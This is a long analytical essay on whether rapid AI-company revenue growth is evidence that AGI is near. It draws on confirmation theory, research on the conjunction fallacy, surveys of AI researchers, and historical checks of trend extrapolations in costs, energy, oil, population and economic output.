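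Another philosopher of science, Rudolf Carnap, objected that "confirms" can mean two things, which Yablo and Fitelson call by his names, "firmness" and "increase in firmness", in *When Confirmation Transmits*. Evidence makes a claim firm if the claim's probability given the evidence is above some threshold, such as 90 percent, and firmer if the evidence raises that probability at all. Hempel's condition holds for firmness, because if the probability of the revenue is above 90 percent, the probability of AGI must be too. It does not hold for increases in firmness.

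Carnap thought Hempel had slipped from one meaning to the other without noticing. Huber finds this uncharitable and argues that Hempel meant firmness in all the conditions he kept. The condition fails for increases in probability whoever is right about what Hempel meant.

For example, suppose that governments drop a plan to cap what any one AI company may earn. The doubter raises her probability of the revenue, if AGI arrives, from 50 to 80 percent. The news is not evidence about whether AGI will arrive, so her forecast for AGI stays at 20 percent, while her revenue forecast rises from 10 to 16 percent. In the critic's terms, the same number of paths pass through A, but more of them go on to B.

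| | Before any news | After this year's growth | After governments drop the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives (A) | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| Revenue reaches $10 trillion if AGI arrives | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Revenue reaches $10 trillion (B) | 10% | 17% | 16% |
| AGI arrives without that revenue | 10% | 17% | 4% |

The revenue forecast rises by about the same amount in both cases, but only the growth is evidence for AGI. Yablo and Fitelson use a simpler example with playing cards. Learning that a card is black doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but leaves the chance that it is an ace at 1 in 13.

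Evidence for B can even count against A. Earman and Salmon, in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, repeat Carnap's example of a chess tournament with ten players, each equally likely to win. Five players are from out of town, and seven are either from out of town or seniors. Five of the ten are women, of whom three are seniors from out of town and two are local juniors. Learning that a woman won raises the chance that the winner is from out of town (B) from 50 to 60 percent, but lowers the chance that the winner is from out of town or a senior (A) from 70 to 60 percent.

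If the leading AI companies merged, the reduced competition might lower the chance of AGI by the deadline from 20 to 18 percent. But the merged company would have a better chance of earning $10 trillion if AGI did arrive, say 80 percent instead of 50. The forecast probability of earning $10 trillion would then rise from 10 to about 14 percent, even though AGI had become less likely.

These cases are possible because, under the strict link, P(A) is the sum of P(B) and P(A without B). When B becomes more likely, A does too unless A without B becomes less likely by at least as much. In Yablo and Fitelson's exact theorem, the change in P(A) equals the change in P(B) minus the change in the probability of "if A happens, so does B", a statement they count as true whenever A does not happen. When governments dropped the cap, the probability of B rose by 6 points and that of the statement also rose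 by 6, from 90 to 96 percent, so P(A) stayed the same. Support in the theorem is measured in percentage points. On some other measures, such as the ratio of the new probability to the old, comparing the support for B with the support for the statement does not always show whether A has become more likely.

In *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, Roche and Shogenji compare three conditions, each of which guarantees that evidence for B is also evidence for A. The first is that the evidence does not make A happening without B less likely. The second is that the evidence makes B more likely than A was before. The third, which they prefer, is that the evidence would not make A less likely even if we knew that B was not going to happen.

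All three fail when governments drop the cap. The probability of AGI without the revenue falls from 10 to 4 percent, and the probability of the revenue reaches only 16 percent, below AGI's original 20 percent. If the doubter knew that the revenue would fall short, she would have given AGI a probability of 11 percent before the news and about 5 percent afterwards.

Roche and Shogenji prefer their condition partly because its full form also works when the link is only probable, where support can fail more easily. They point out that academic philosophers are especially likely to have doctorates, and people with doctorates are especially likely to be well paid, but it does not follow that academic philosophers are especially likely to be well paid.

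Hempel also considered the reverse rule, that evidence for a hypothesis confirms anything that implies it. Under this rule, someone making a forward argument could count evidence for more computing power as evidence for AGI merely because AGI requires that computing power. Hempel gave up the rule because, together with the harmless rule that evidence confirms whatever it implies, it lets anything confirm anything. For example, today's rain implies, and so confirms, the statement "either it rained today or the bakery will go bankrupt." The bakery's bankruptcy also implies that statement, so by the reverse rule the rain confirms that the bakery will go bankrupt.

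### Where the critic was right

As the critic said, any estimate for the revenue contains an estimate for AGI, since P(A) is one of the two numbers multiplied to get P(B). The further claim, that any evidence for the revenue is also evidence for AGI, becomes true once the revenue forecast is high enough. News like the dropped cap could at most make the doubter certain that AGI would bring the revenue, which would raise her revenue forecast to 20 percent. Anything that raises it further must also raise her estimate of AGI. An enthusiast who wants to persuade her that the $10 trillion is more likely than not therefore needs evidence that would raise her estimate of AGI from 20 percent to more than 50 percent. The critic's advice to present such evidence directly as evidence for AGI seems right.

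The advice is harder to follow when the forecast comes from someone with private information. Suppose a bank that has seen the company's order book puts a 50 percent chance on the company earning $10 trillion. The doubter cannot inspect the order book, but if she trusts the bank, its forecast is a reason to raise her estimate of the probability of AGI. She should first find out whether the bank considered what the company would need to earn that much. If the bank only extrapolated the past trend, she has learned little from its forecast.

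### The twins in numbers

Philosophers have used the same mathematics to analyse failures of transmission, where evidence supports a premise but does not support the conclusion through that premise. In one example, Wright's twins, Jessica and Jocelyn, go to a school with 100 pupils, and you meet one of the pupils at random. B is the claim that she is Jessica, and A is the claim that she is not Jocelyn, so B implies A. Before you see her face, B has a 1 percent chance of being true and A has a 99 percent chance. Her face rules out everyone except the twins, which raises B by 49 points and lowers A by 49 points, leaving both at 50 percent. This is close to the worst possible case, because Yablo and Fitelson show that the two changes cannot both be as large as 50 points.

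Samir Okasha proposed a Bayesian model of such failures in 2004, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Formalizations of the Information-Dependence Template* compares it with two later ones. In Okasha's model, B implies A, and the evidence supports B only if we take A as given. Because B implies A, P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A), so evidence that raises P(B | A) without raising P(B) must lower P(A). For instance, if P(B | A) rises from 50 to 80 percent while P(B) stays at 10 percent, P(A) falls from 20 to 12.5 percent.

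The twins example does not fit this model, because seeing the girl's face makes it much more likely that she is Jessica, even without assuming that she is not Jocelyn. Jake Chandler raised this kind of objection with the example of a striped zoo animal that might be a zebra or a cleverly painted mule. Seeing the stripes makes both possibilities more likely. Luca Moretti, in *Wright, Okasha and Chandler on transmission failure* (2012), agrees and adds that most of Wright's own examples violate Okasha's condition in the same way.

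Moretti also thinks that Okasha asked the wrong question about A. If the support for B depends on taking A as given, we should ask whether the evidence supports A under that same assumption. It never does, because A is then already certain. Okasha's proof is about whether the evidence supports A when we do not take A as given.

Chandler (2010), in *The transmission of support*, proposed a replacement for Okasha's model that he said avoids its "serious shortcomings". In Chandler's model, evidence justifies a claim if it raises the claim's probability above the threshold for reasonable belief. Transmission fails if the evidence justifies B without making A more likely.

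Suppose the threshold for reasonable belief is 90 percent, and Jocelyn is so often abroad that you are twenty times less likely to meet her than Jessica. Seeing the girl's face raises the probability that she is Jessica from 1 percent to about 95 percent, and lowers the probability that she is not Jocelyn from 99.95 percent to about 95 percent. You can reasonably believe both, but seeing her face supports only the first.

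In Chandler's model, transmission can fail only if A was above the threshold beforehand, but it does not always fail in that case. Moretti wanted a condition that guarantees failure, so he asked whether the evidence could justify A for the first time, which it cannot do if A was already above the threshold.

The two models differ on Moretti's example of a lottery with 5,000 tickets, exactly one of which was bought by someone born in 1970. Before we see the winner's passport, it is already 99.98 percent likely that she was not born in 1970. The passport shows that she was born in 1980, which makes this more likely still. In Chandler's model, the support transmits to the conclusion that she was not born in 1970. In Moretti's it does not, because we already had a justification for that conclusion, although he accepts that the passport strengthens it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes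 that if his condition also ruled out strengthening, no valid argument could ever strengthen a justification that someone already had. Moretti tentatively proposed a further model to cover both first justifications and the strengthening of existing ones.

The question is still open. In *When warrant transmits and when it doesn’t*, Moretti and Tommaso Piazza give a Bayesian counterexample to Wright's analysis. The replies they consider include dismissing the counterexample and developing a better account of transmission failure.

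Transmission does not fail in any of these models for someone who gives AGI a 20 percent probability. In Chandler's and Moretti's models, it fails only if A was above the threshold to begin with. If some evidence raised this doubter's probability for the $10 trillion above 90 percent, it would also raise her probability for AGI from 20 percent to above 90 percent, so transmission would succeed in both models. Okasha's model would apply only if the growth made AGI less likely. The doubter's objection must therefore be to the step from the growth to the $10 trillion.

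Under Chandler's and Moretti's models, some enthusiasts' reasoning does involve a failure. Someone might already have been 95 percent sure of AGI by 2028 and given it a 50 percent chance of bringing the revenue. If this year's growth persuades him that the chance is 96 percent, but doesn't change his mind about AGI itself, his revenue forecast rises from about 48 percent to 91 percent, which is above the threshold. He can now reasonably expect the $10 trillion, but only because he already expected AGI.

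## Experiments and surveys on how people judge linked forecasts

Readers of the revenue argument disagreed about whether it was circular, and psychologists have studied what leads people to judge an argument circular. In experiments published in 2002, Lance Rips found that these judgements depended heavily on whether an argument repeated an earlier claim and whether the repetition fell within the same line of justification. They depended very little on whether the claim rested on information that both sides accepted.

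If this carries over to written forecasts, people will often miss the kind of circularity that critics see in the revenue argument. Critics object that the argument's trend premise lacks independent support. This is a doubt about shared information, since the argument doesn't repeat any claim.

In their research on preschoolers, Corriveau and Kurkul (2015) define circularity more narrowly, calling an explanation circular if it only restates the question. They cite several studies, including Rips's, as showing that adults and older children prefer noncircular explanations. The revenue argument is not circular in this sense, since it adds growth figures to the question of when AGI will arrive.

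Circular arguments can persuade people, sometimes reasonably. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, observe that such arguments have the same structure as others that people widely accept, and suggest that the problem is their content. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, tested how strong people find them. In one dialogue, a man hears a loud noise and takes it as a sign of a thunderstorm. When his partner suggests it could have been a plane, he replies that it was thunder, because he thinks there is a thunderstorm. Participants thought she should be more convinced if the couple were at a woodland campsite than if they were near an airport.

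His reply adds no evidence in either place, but the noise has fewer other explanations at the campsite. Similarly, the revenue argument will convince someone who can think of no explanation for tenfold growth except approaching AGI, but not someone who has watched many young companies grow fast. The experiment used a short invented dialogue with nothing at stake, so it is weak evidence of how people treat a forecast they might invest in.

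### The invasion of Poland

People also misjudge linked events when nobody is arguing with them. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) surveyed 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that this suspension would also happen. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

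The invasion and the suspension cannot both happen unless the suspension happens, so the pair cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. Yet the forecasters' average estimate for the pair was more than three times their average for the suspension. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters also gave a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption a 0.22 percent chance, but gave the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36 percent chance. In a similar test, 245 students gave a 2.2 percent chance to a North American flood that drowned more than a thousand people, and a 3.1 percent chance to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

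*Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one of the two statements. The first group's statement didn't mention an invasion, so that group had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

A better defence of the forecasters is that the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a way relations could break down. On this view, neither group made a mistake in logic, and no individual gave two inconsistent answers, but the first group must have overlooked a route to the event it was estimating. Combining one number from each group would still give an impossible result. The experiment also concerned very unlikely events, and the forecasters chose from nine categories running from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more, so the exact ratio between the averages is not very reliable.

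Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is if its cause happens than how likely both are, and that the first estimate raises the second. A doubter who gives AGI a 20 percent chance, and thinks that AGI would have a 50 percent chance of bringing in $10 trillion in revenue, should give the two together a 10 percent chance. If her estimate moved halfway towards 50 percent, she would say 30 percent, which is more than she gives AGI. Arguing backward from that 30 percent would then appear to show that she had underestimated AGI.

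People seem much more likely to judge two things together as more probable than one of them alone when they see a causal connection between the two. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead paired his heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, only 29 percent of another 90 students made this mistake.

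People do better when both events are measured on the same scale. In another problem, a student runner whose best mile that season was 4:06 was about to race again. None of the 96 students who ranked the possible outcomes thought he was more likely to run under four minutes than under 4:06. But 76 percent ranked "a second half under 1:55 and a mile under four minutes" as more likely than one of its two parts, and 48 percent ranked it as more likely than both. Similarly, few people would think a company was more likely to earn $10 trillion than $1 trillion, but they could more easily miss that forecasting $10 trillion might commit them to forecasting AGI.

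### Stories and explanations

Adding a motive can have the same effect as adding a cause. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation to 171 students, who ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 percent did. The motive rules out killings for any other reason, so adding it can only make the finding less probable.

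Imagining or explaining an event can make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll had people imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought that outcome more likely. In a study Lee Ross and colleagues reported in 1977, people read a psychiatric patient's history and then had to explain a later event in the patient's life. They rated that event as more likely, even if they knew it was hypothetical.

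One way to test a trend premise is to describe how it could come true, such as how an AI company might go from $10 billion to $10 trillion. This helps people find out what the forecast requires, but it may also make them too confident in it. Describing how growth might stall could help balance this.

Researchers disagree about how easily people can avoid the conjunction fallacy. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people think about frequencies ("how many out of 100?") instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Asking for percentages is not enough to prevent the fallacy. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in the health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the second group.

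People sometimes judge linked events better when the link is spelled out. In a problem about bets on a die, one sequence of colours was the same as another with an extra roll at the start. Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students an argument that the longer sequence could never come up without the shorter one, and a rival argument that the longer one looked more typical of the die. The valid argument convinced 76 percent of the students. A similar argument was much less effective when the question was about somebody's personality and job.

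### Extending a curve

In experiments from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found that people who extend an exponential series by eye guess far too low. The revenue argument avoids this error because its author calculated the future values from a growth rate. But someone who finds $10 trillion by the end of 2028 absurd at first sight may be reacting partly to how much faster repeated multiplication grows than people intuitively expect.

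People also tend to damp trends on a graph, forecasting lower values than a rising trend implies and higher values than a falling one implies. They may be making an error by starting from the last point and not adjusting far enough, or they may have learned from experience that most trends fade. Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers tested these explanations in 2013. For series with shallow slopes, people's forecasts rose more steeply than the trend, which too little adjustment cannot explain. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people expect the kinds of trend common in their surroundings.

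In laboratory studies, the right answer usually comes from the formula that the experimenter used to produce the series, so someone who damps the trend, expecting it to flatten, will be wrong. Nobody has such a formula for Anthropic's revenue. A sceptic who expects its growth to slow may have a good reason for damping if the historical record shows that comparable trends usually flattened.

### Every task and every occupation

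AI researchers have given very different dates for closely linked events. AI Impacts, a research project, regularly surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption.

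The 1,714 answers about tasks gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 774 answers about occupations gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. If so, full automation of occupations is the precondition (A) and full automation of tasks is the dependent event (B). A 50 percent chance of automating all tasks by 2047 then requires at least a 50 percent chance of automating all occupations by 2047, but the researchers asked about occupations did not reach 50 percent until 2116.

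The fourth round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, surveyed researchers in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the forecast dates had moved to 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
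|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Different people answered the two questions, so the gap does not show that any one researcher was inconsistent. But in 2023 AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves. If everyone had thought A at least as likely as B by every date, the averages should have been in that order too, apart from the effects of curve fitting and chance differences between the groups. Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps in four rounds.

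Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap exists. They mention that only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The researchers asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This could have made them think of particular obstacles, much as the mention of Poland may have made people think of a particular cause. Or perhaps many respondents did not accept the link, because they pictured "tasks" as small, separate pieces of work and thought a job involved more than that.

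The wording of a single question also affects the answers. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the years by which an event would reach certain probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for certain years. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates depend on how analysts choose to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. This is a particular problem for a date like 2116, because the longest period in the second form of the question was usually 50 years.

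Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. Someone who had seen a third of the distance covered in ten years would expect the rest to take another twenty years at the same pace. The median projection of this kind was 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for every task when asked directly, and far below the 93 years they gave for every occupation.

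In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi finds further contradictions in the 2023 answers. The median respondent saw only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after it could do every task better and more cheaply. Zvi considers this absurd because he thinks a machine that beats people at everything is already vastly better. This inconsistency is less clear than the one about occupations, since a machine could beat people at everything by a small margin.

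### Asking experts about the link

If experts expect AGI in, say, 2040 and an AI company with $10 trillion in revenue in 2045, their forecasts are consistent with the revenue argument's premise that such revenue requires AGI, but equally consistent with the two being unrelated. Experts who expect the revenue first might reject the premise, or might not have thought about it while answering. The surveys of AI researchers suggest that respondents can put two events in the wrong order, far apart, even when one requires the other almost by definition.

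It would be better to ask the same people about both events with the same deadline, and then ask how likely it is that AGI would have arrived if a company were earning that much. Their reasons also matter, especially how much they think AI could earn without being AGI, because a percentage alone could just reflect how likely they already think AGI is. The sample may still leave out people with relevant knowledge. Only about 10 percent of those invited responded to the 2024 survey, and its authors thought it probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

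People with very different forecasts can still agree on how two outcomes are linked. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, which published the research. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, all surveyed in August 2026. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected 28 percent. But people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was very similar in both groups.

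A dispute between these groups about future unemployment would therefore mostly be about what AI will be able to do. However, Sacher and colleagues found the relationship by comparing different people's answers, and someone who is generally gloomy about AI might give high figures for both without thinking that one leads to the other.

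## How past trend extrapolations turned out

The trend premise of the revenue argument extends a curve far beyond the observed range. Forecasters have done the same with many other curves, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Technology costs

In the most systematic check, *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered yearly costs or prices for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over time. For each product, they went back to a past year, estimated the trend from six years of data, extended it and compared the result with what happened. Repeating this from every possible starting year produced 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

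In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *h* years ahead, the average squared error, measured against the size of a typical yearly shock, should be

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*h* + *h*²/*m*).

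The *h* in the second bracket comes from the accumulated shocks, and the *h*²/*m* comes from misjudging the slope, which causes a larger error the further one extends the line. The fraction in front is there because the forecaster has to estimate the size of a typical shock. Six years of data contain five yearly changes, so *m* is 5 and the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead and 200 for twenty. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it grows about ninefold.

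The real errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Shocks tended to follow others in the same direction, and once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predictions matched the real errors. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that costs fell a little more slowly than the trend implied.

The solar panel forecast was based on 33 yearly changes, with costs falling by about 10 percent a year. The estimates imply a price of around 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013, with about a one in three chance of a price outside the range from 5 to 42 cents. The estimated chance of no fall at all by 2030 was about 5 percent. Extending a trend can therefore be well worthwhile even when the result is very uncertain.

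The method does not work for Anthropic's revenue. Three years of tenfold growth give only three yearly changes, and the formula divides by zero when *m* is 3. Three changes are too few to show how much growth varies from year to year, so the average squared error has no finite value.

Revenue is also a total, so the size of the market eventually limits its growth, while a cost can keep halving without meeting such a limit. Farmer and Lafond suspected that production was more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) note that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their deployment has to slow down before then. Solar costs could still keep falling. Extending the cost trend gives about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law,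 which ties the fall in costs to the total amount produced so far, plausible slower deployment gives $12 to $15.

### Which technologies got into the test

Farmer and Lafond used each product's whole history to decide whether it was improving, and so excluded 13 products, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which products to exclude. The test therefore measures how well trends held among technologies that turned out to improve, which makes trend-following look safer than it was. Technologies that failed so early that nobody compiled their costs are also missing.

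Long records also count for more, because they offer more starting years and more outcomes to check. The longest, for the price of milk in the United States, covers 79 years and accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about a fifth. Milk got cheaper by about 2 percent a year, with little deviation from that trend. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight made no important difference, and neither did removing half of them at random. Those checks address milk's large share of the forecasts, but not the absence of products that never made it into the sample.

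Experts seem to predict costs less accurately than trend extrapolation does. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues found that projections from past cost data were more accurate than experts' forecasts of energy technology costs. Experts have erred in both directions. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, while *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

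Experts can still help when a technology is too new to have a cost curve. In a 2024 study, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customising they needed, then used the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast its costs would fall. When the researchers tried this method on solar and wind power, 83 to 100 percent of the projected range overlapped with actual costs.

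Nobody can yet test AGI forecasts this way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has no resolved forecasts for judging how reliable its methods are.

### Energy demand

American energy use had grown along with the economy for decades, so the trend seemed safe to extend. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared old forecasts of energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules).

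| Forecast | When made | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | 37% |
| Dupree and West, for the US government | Before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | 95% |
| Dupree's revision | 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgensen | 1979 | 168 | 63% |

Dupree and West assumed that energy use would grow 3.6 percent a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades. After the oil embargo of 1973, Americans began to use energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped keeping pace with the economy. Hudson and Jorgensen, who made their forecast after the embargo, guessed the oil and electricity prices of 2000 about right but overestimated energy use by more than 60 percent. Their model could not represent how far technology would change in response.

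The 1963 forecast shows that a single success can mislead. It was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because its underestimate of growth in the 1960s offset its failure to account for the embargo. Anyone who checked it in 1980 would have had good reason to trust it, but it became increasingly inaccurate after that.

Forecasters also used some of these trends to argue for something new. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power in the United States, projected continued rapid growth in electricity use to argue that the country would want many nuclear plants. This is close to a backward argument, because it inferred the plants from electricity use that supposedly depended on them. Utilities did order plants, but after the oil shocks growth in electricity use dropped to a few percent a year, before all those plants were needed. The plants also did not become cheaper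 as predicted, and new orders had stopped by the 1980s.

In the 1960s Chauncey Starr extended another trend, the share of the country's energy that went into making electricity. The share had been growing by 2.6 percent a year, and at that rate it would have reached 50 percent in 2000 and passed 100 percent in about 2027. The actual share in 2000 was 33 percent. Craig and colleagues note that Starr did not consider where the growth would have to stop.

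In the late 1970s the California Energy Commission correctly predicted that electricity demand would grow more slowly. Nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so the commission reasoned that air conditioners could not keep adding to demand as they had. The prediction could have failed if people had built much bigger houses or kept them much colder, but the commission had identified what was driving the trend and shown that it was running out.

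### Filling the gap with oil

Official oil forecasters have often used a backward argument to project supply from OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that includes Saudi Arabia. They project world demand, subtract what they expect other producers to supply, and assign the remainder to OPEC. Analysts call this remainder the "call on OPEC". The trend premise is that demand will reach the projected level, and the link premise is that it can do so only if OPEC supplies the rest.

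The subtraction does not show that OPEC members can or want to produce that much. It also magnifies errors. Suppose the forecaster expects demand of 100 million barrels a day and supply of 60 million from other producers, which leaves 40 million for OPEC. If demand turns out 10 percent lower and those producers supply 10 percent more, OPEC needs to supply only 24 million, or 40 percent less than projected.

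Something like this happened after the price rises of the 1970s. Consumers cut back, new fields opened in places such as the North Sea, and OPEC's output fell by nearly half between 1979 and 1985. The call on OPEC is a useful conditional forecast of what OPEC would have to produce if the other projections were right, but it is a poor prediction of what OPEC will actually produce.

US net oil imports are a similar remainder, roughly consumption minus domestic production. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the agency's main projections since 1994 with what happened. The average error was 10.5 percent for oil consumption, 19.4 percent for domestic crude production and 488 percent for net imports. The error for net imports is so large partly because actual net imports fell close to zero, but the projections also got the direction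 wrong. Every edition of the Outlook from 1998 to 2018 projected that the country would remain a net importer through 2020, but it became a net exporter in late 2019.

Consumption was somewhat lower than projected, but the main surprise was domestic production. Drillers learned to get oil out of shale and other dense rock, and output rose so fast that it exceeded even the projections that assumed plentiful oil and rapid technical progress, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026). The new domestic oil met demand that the projections had assumed foreign oil would meet. A link premise can fail because nobody has thought of the alternative yet.

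### Infinitely many people

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in *Science* under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They fitted it to 24 estimates of past population, going back to the time of Christ:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. In the middle of 2000, for example, 26.37 years remained. Raised to the power 0.99, that is about 25.5, and dividing 179 billion by it gives 7.0 billion people. The actual figure was about 6.2 billion.

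| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual, from UN estimates (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Mid-1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Mid-2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

Each doubling of the population under this formula takes about half of the time left, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the final date, whereas under exponential growth the doubling time stays constant. The reasoning was that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population would be better at overcoming the hazards that limit other species, and so would grow faster.

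The evidence for the formula looked strong. It missed the 24 estimates by only about 7 percent on average, and its authors calculated that Napoleon could have used it to predict the final date to within 30 years. The formula also did well at first after publication. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday.

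By 1987 the trend had been failing for years. The formula implies an ever-rising growth rate, but the actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s. In 1987 the world population was growing by about 1.8 percent, while the formula implied 2.5 percent. The population was still above the formula's projection only because it had grown faster than the formula implied in earlier decades. The break was therefore visible in growth rates long before it was visible in totals.

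*End of the world in 2026?* dates the visible departure from the curve to around 2000 and attributes it to the formula's omission of limited resources. The fact-checking site Faktoje (2024) attributes the slowdown mainly to falling birth rates, which fits the history better. Resource limits would eventually have stopped the growth, but people began having smaller families before that happened. Food production grew faster than population after 1960, and birth rates fell furthest in many of the countries with the most food.

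Von Foerster and his colleagues also made a backward argument about food. Humanity had always found the technology to support its growing population, and they were confident that it would keep doing so for at least three more generations. So far they have been right about the technology, even though population stopped following the trend that was supposed to require it. A backward argument can reach a true conclusion from a false trend premise, so AGI's arrival would not show that the revenue forecast was a good reason to expect it.

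### Infinite output

David Roodman fitted a similar curve to estimates of world economic output over the past 12,000 years. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite. Roodman did not expect that to happen, and took the result as a sign that the steady growth of recent decades might be less stable than it looks.

The explanation for the long acceleration is much like von Foerster's. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Once families stopped having more children as they got richer, extra output no longer led to extra people. World output grew fastest in the decades after the Second World War and has since grown more slowly, so the acceleration ended at roughly the same time as the population trend.

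In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson argued that AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. If AI systems can do people's work, including research, extra output can pay for more of them, and their ideas can raise output further. He defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, at which the economy doubles in less than three years. Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument in a series of essays in 2021. He added that even the present rate cannot last, since 2 percent growth for another 8,200 years would multiply the economy by more than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

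One could turn Roodman's curve into a backward argument for AI. The trend premise would be that output will accelerate towards infinity in the 2040s, and the link premise would be that it cannot do so unless something like AI takes over the role population growth used to play. The link premise is fairly plausible, since few other things could make the economy double every three years. The trend premise has very little independent support. Growth has not accelerated for half a century, and the main reason to expect it to accelerate again is that AI might cause it to, so using the curve to predict AI would assume the conclusion.

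Davidson and Karnofsky do not need the curve for that purpose, because they reason from AI to growth. They do need the premise that AI would be enough to speed up growth, and the long history gives it some support by suggesting that the loop sped up growth while it was working.

That support is disputed. Ben Garfinkel objected in 2020 that estimates of output thousands of years ago are largely guesswork, and that the record might show one big jump around the Industrial Revolution instead of a continuous acceleration. Others doubt that AI would be enough even if the loop once worked. New ideas may become harder to find faster than AI can add researchers, and some work may still need people. If a tenth of the labour behind every product had to stay human, automating the rest would let everyone move to that tenth, and output could rise at most tenfold. Growth would then stop unless AI took over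 the remaining work too.

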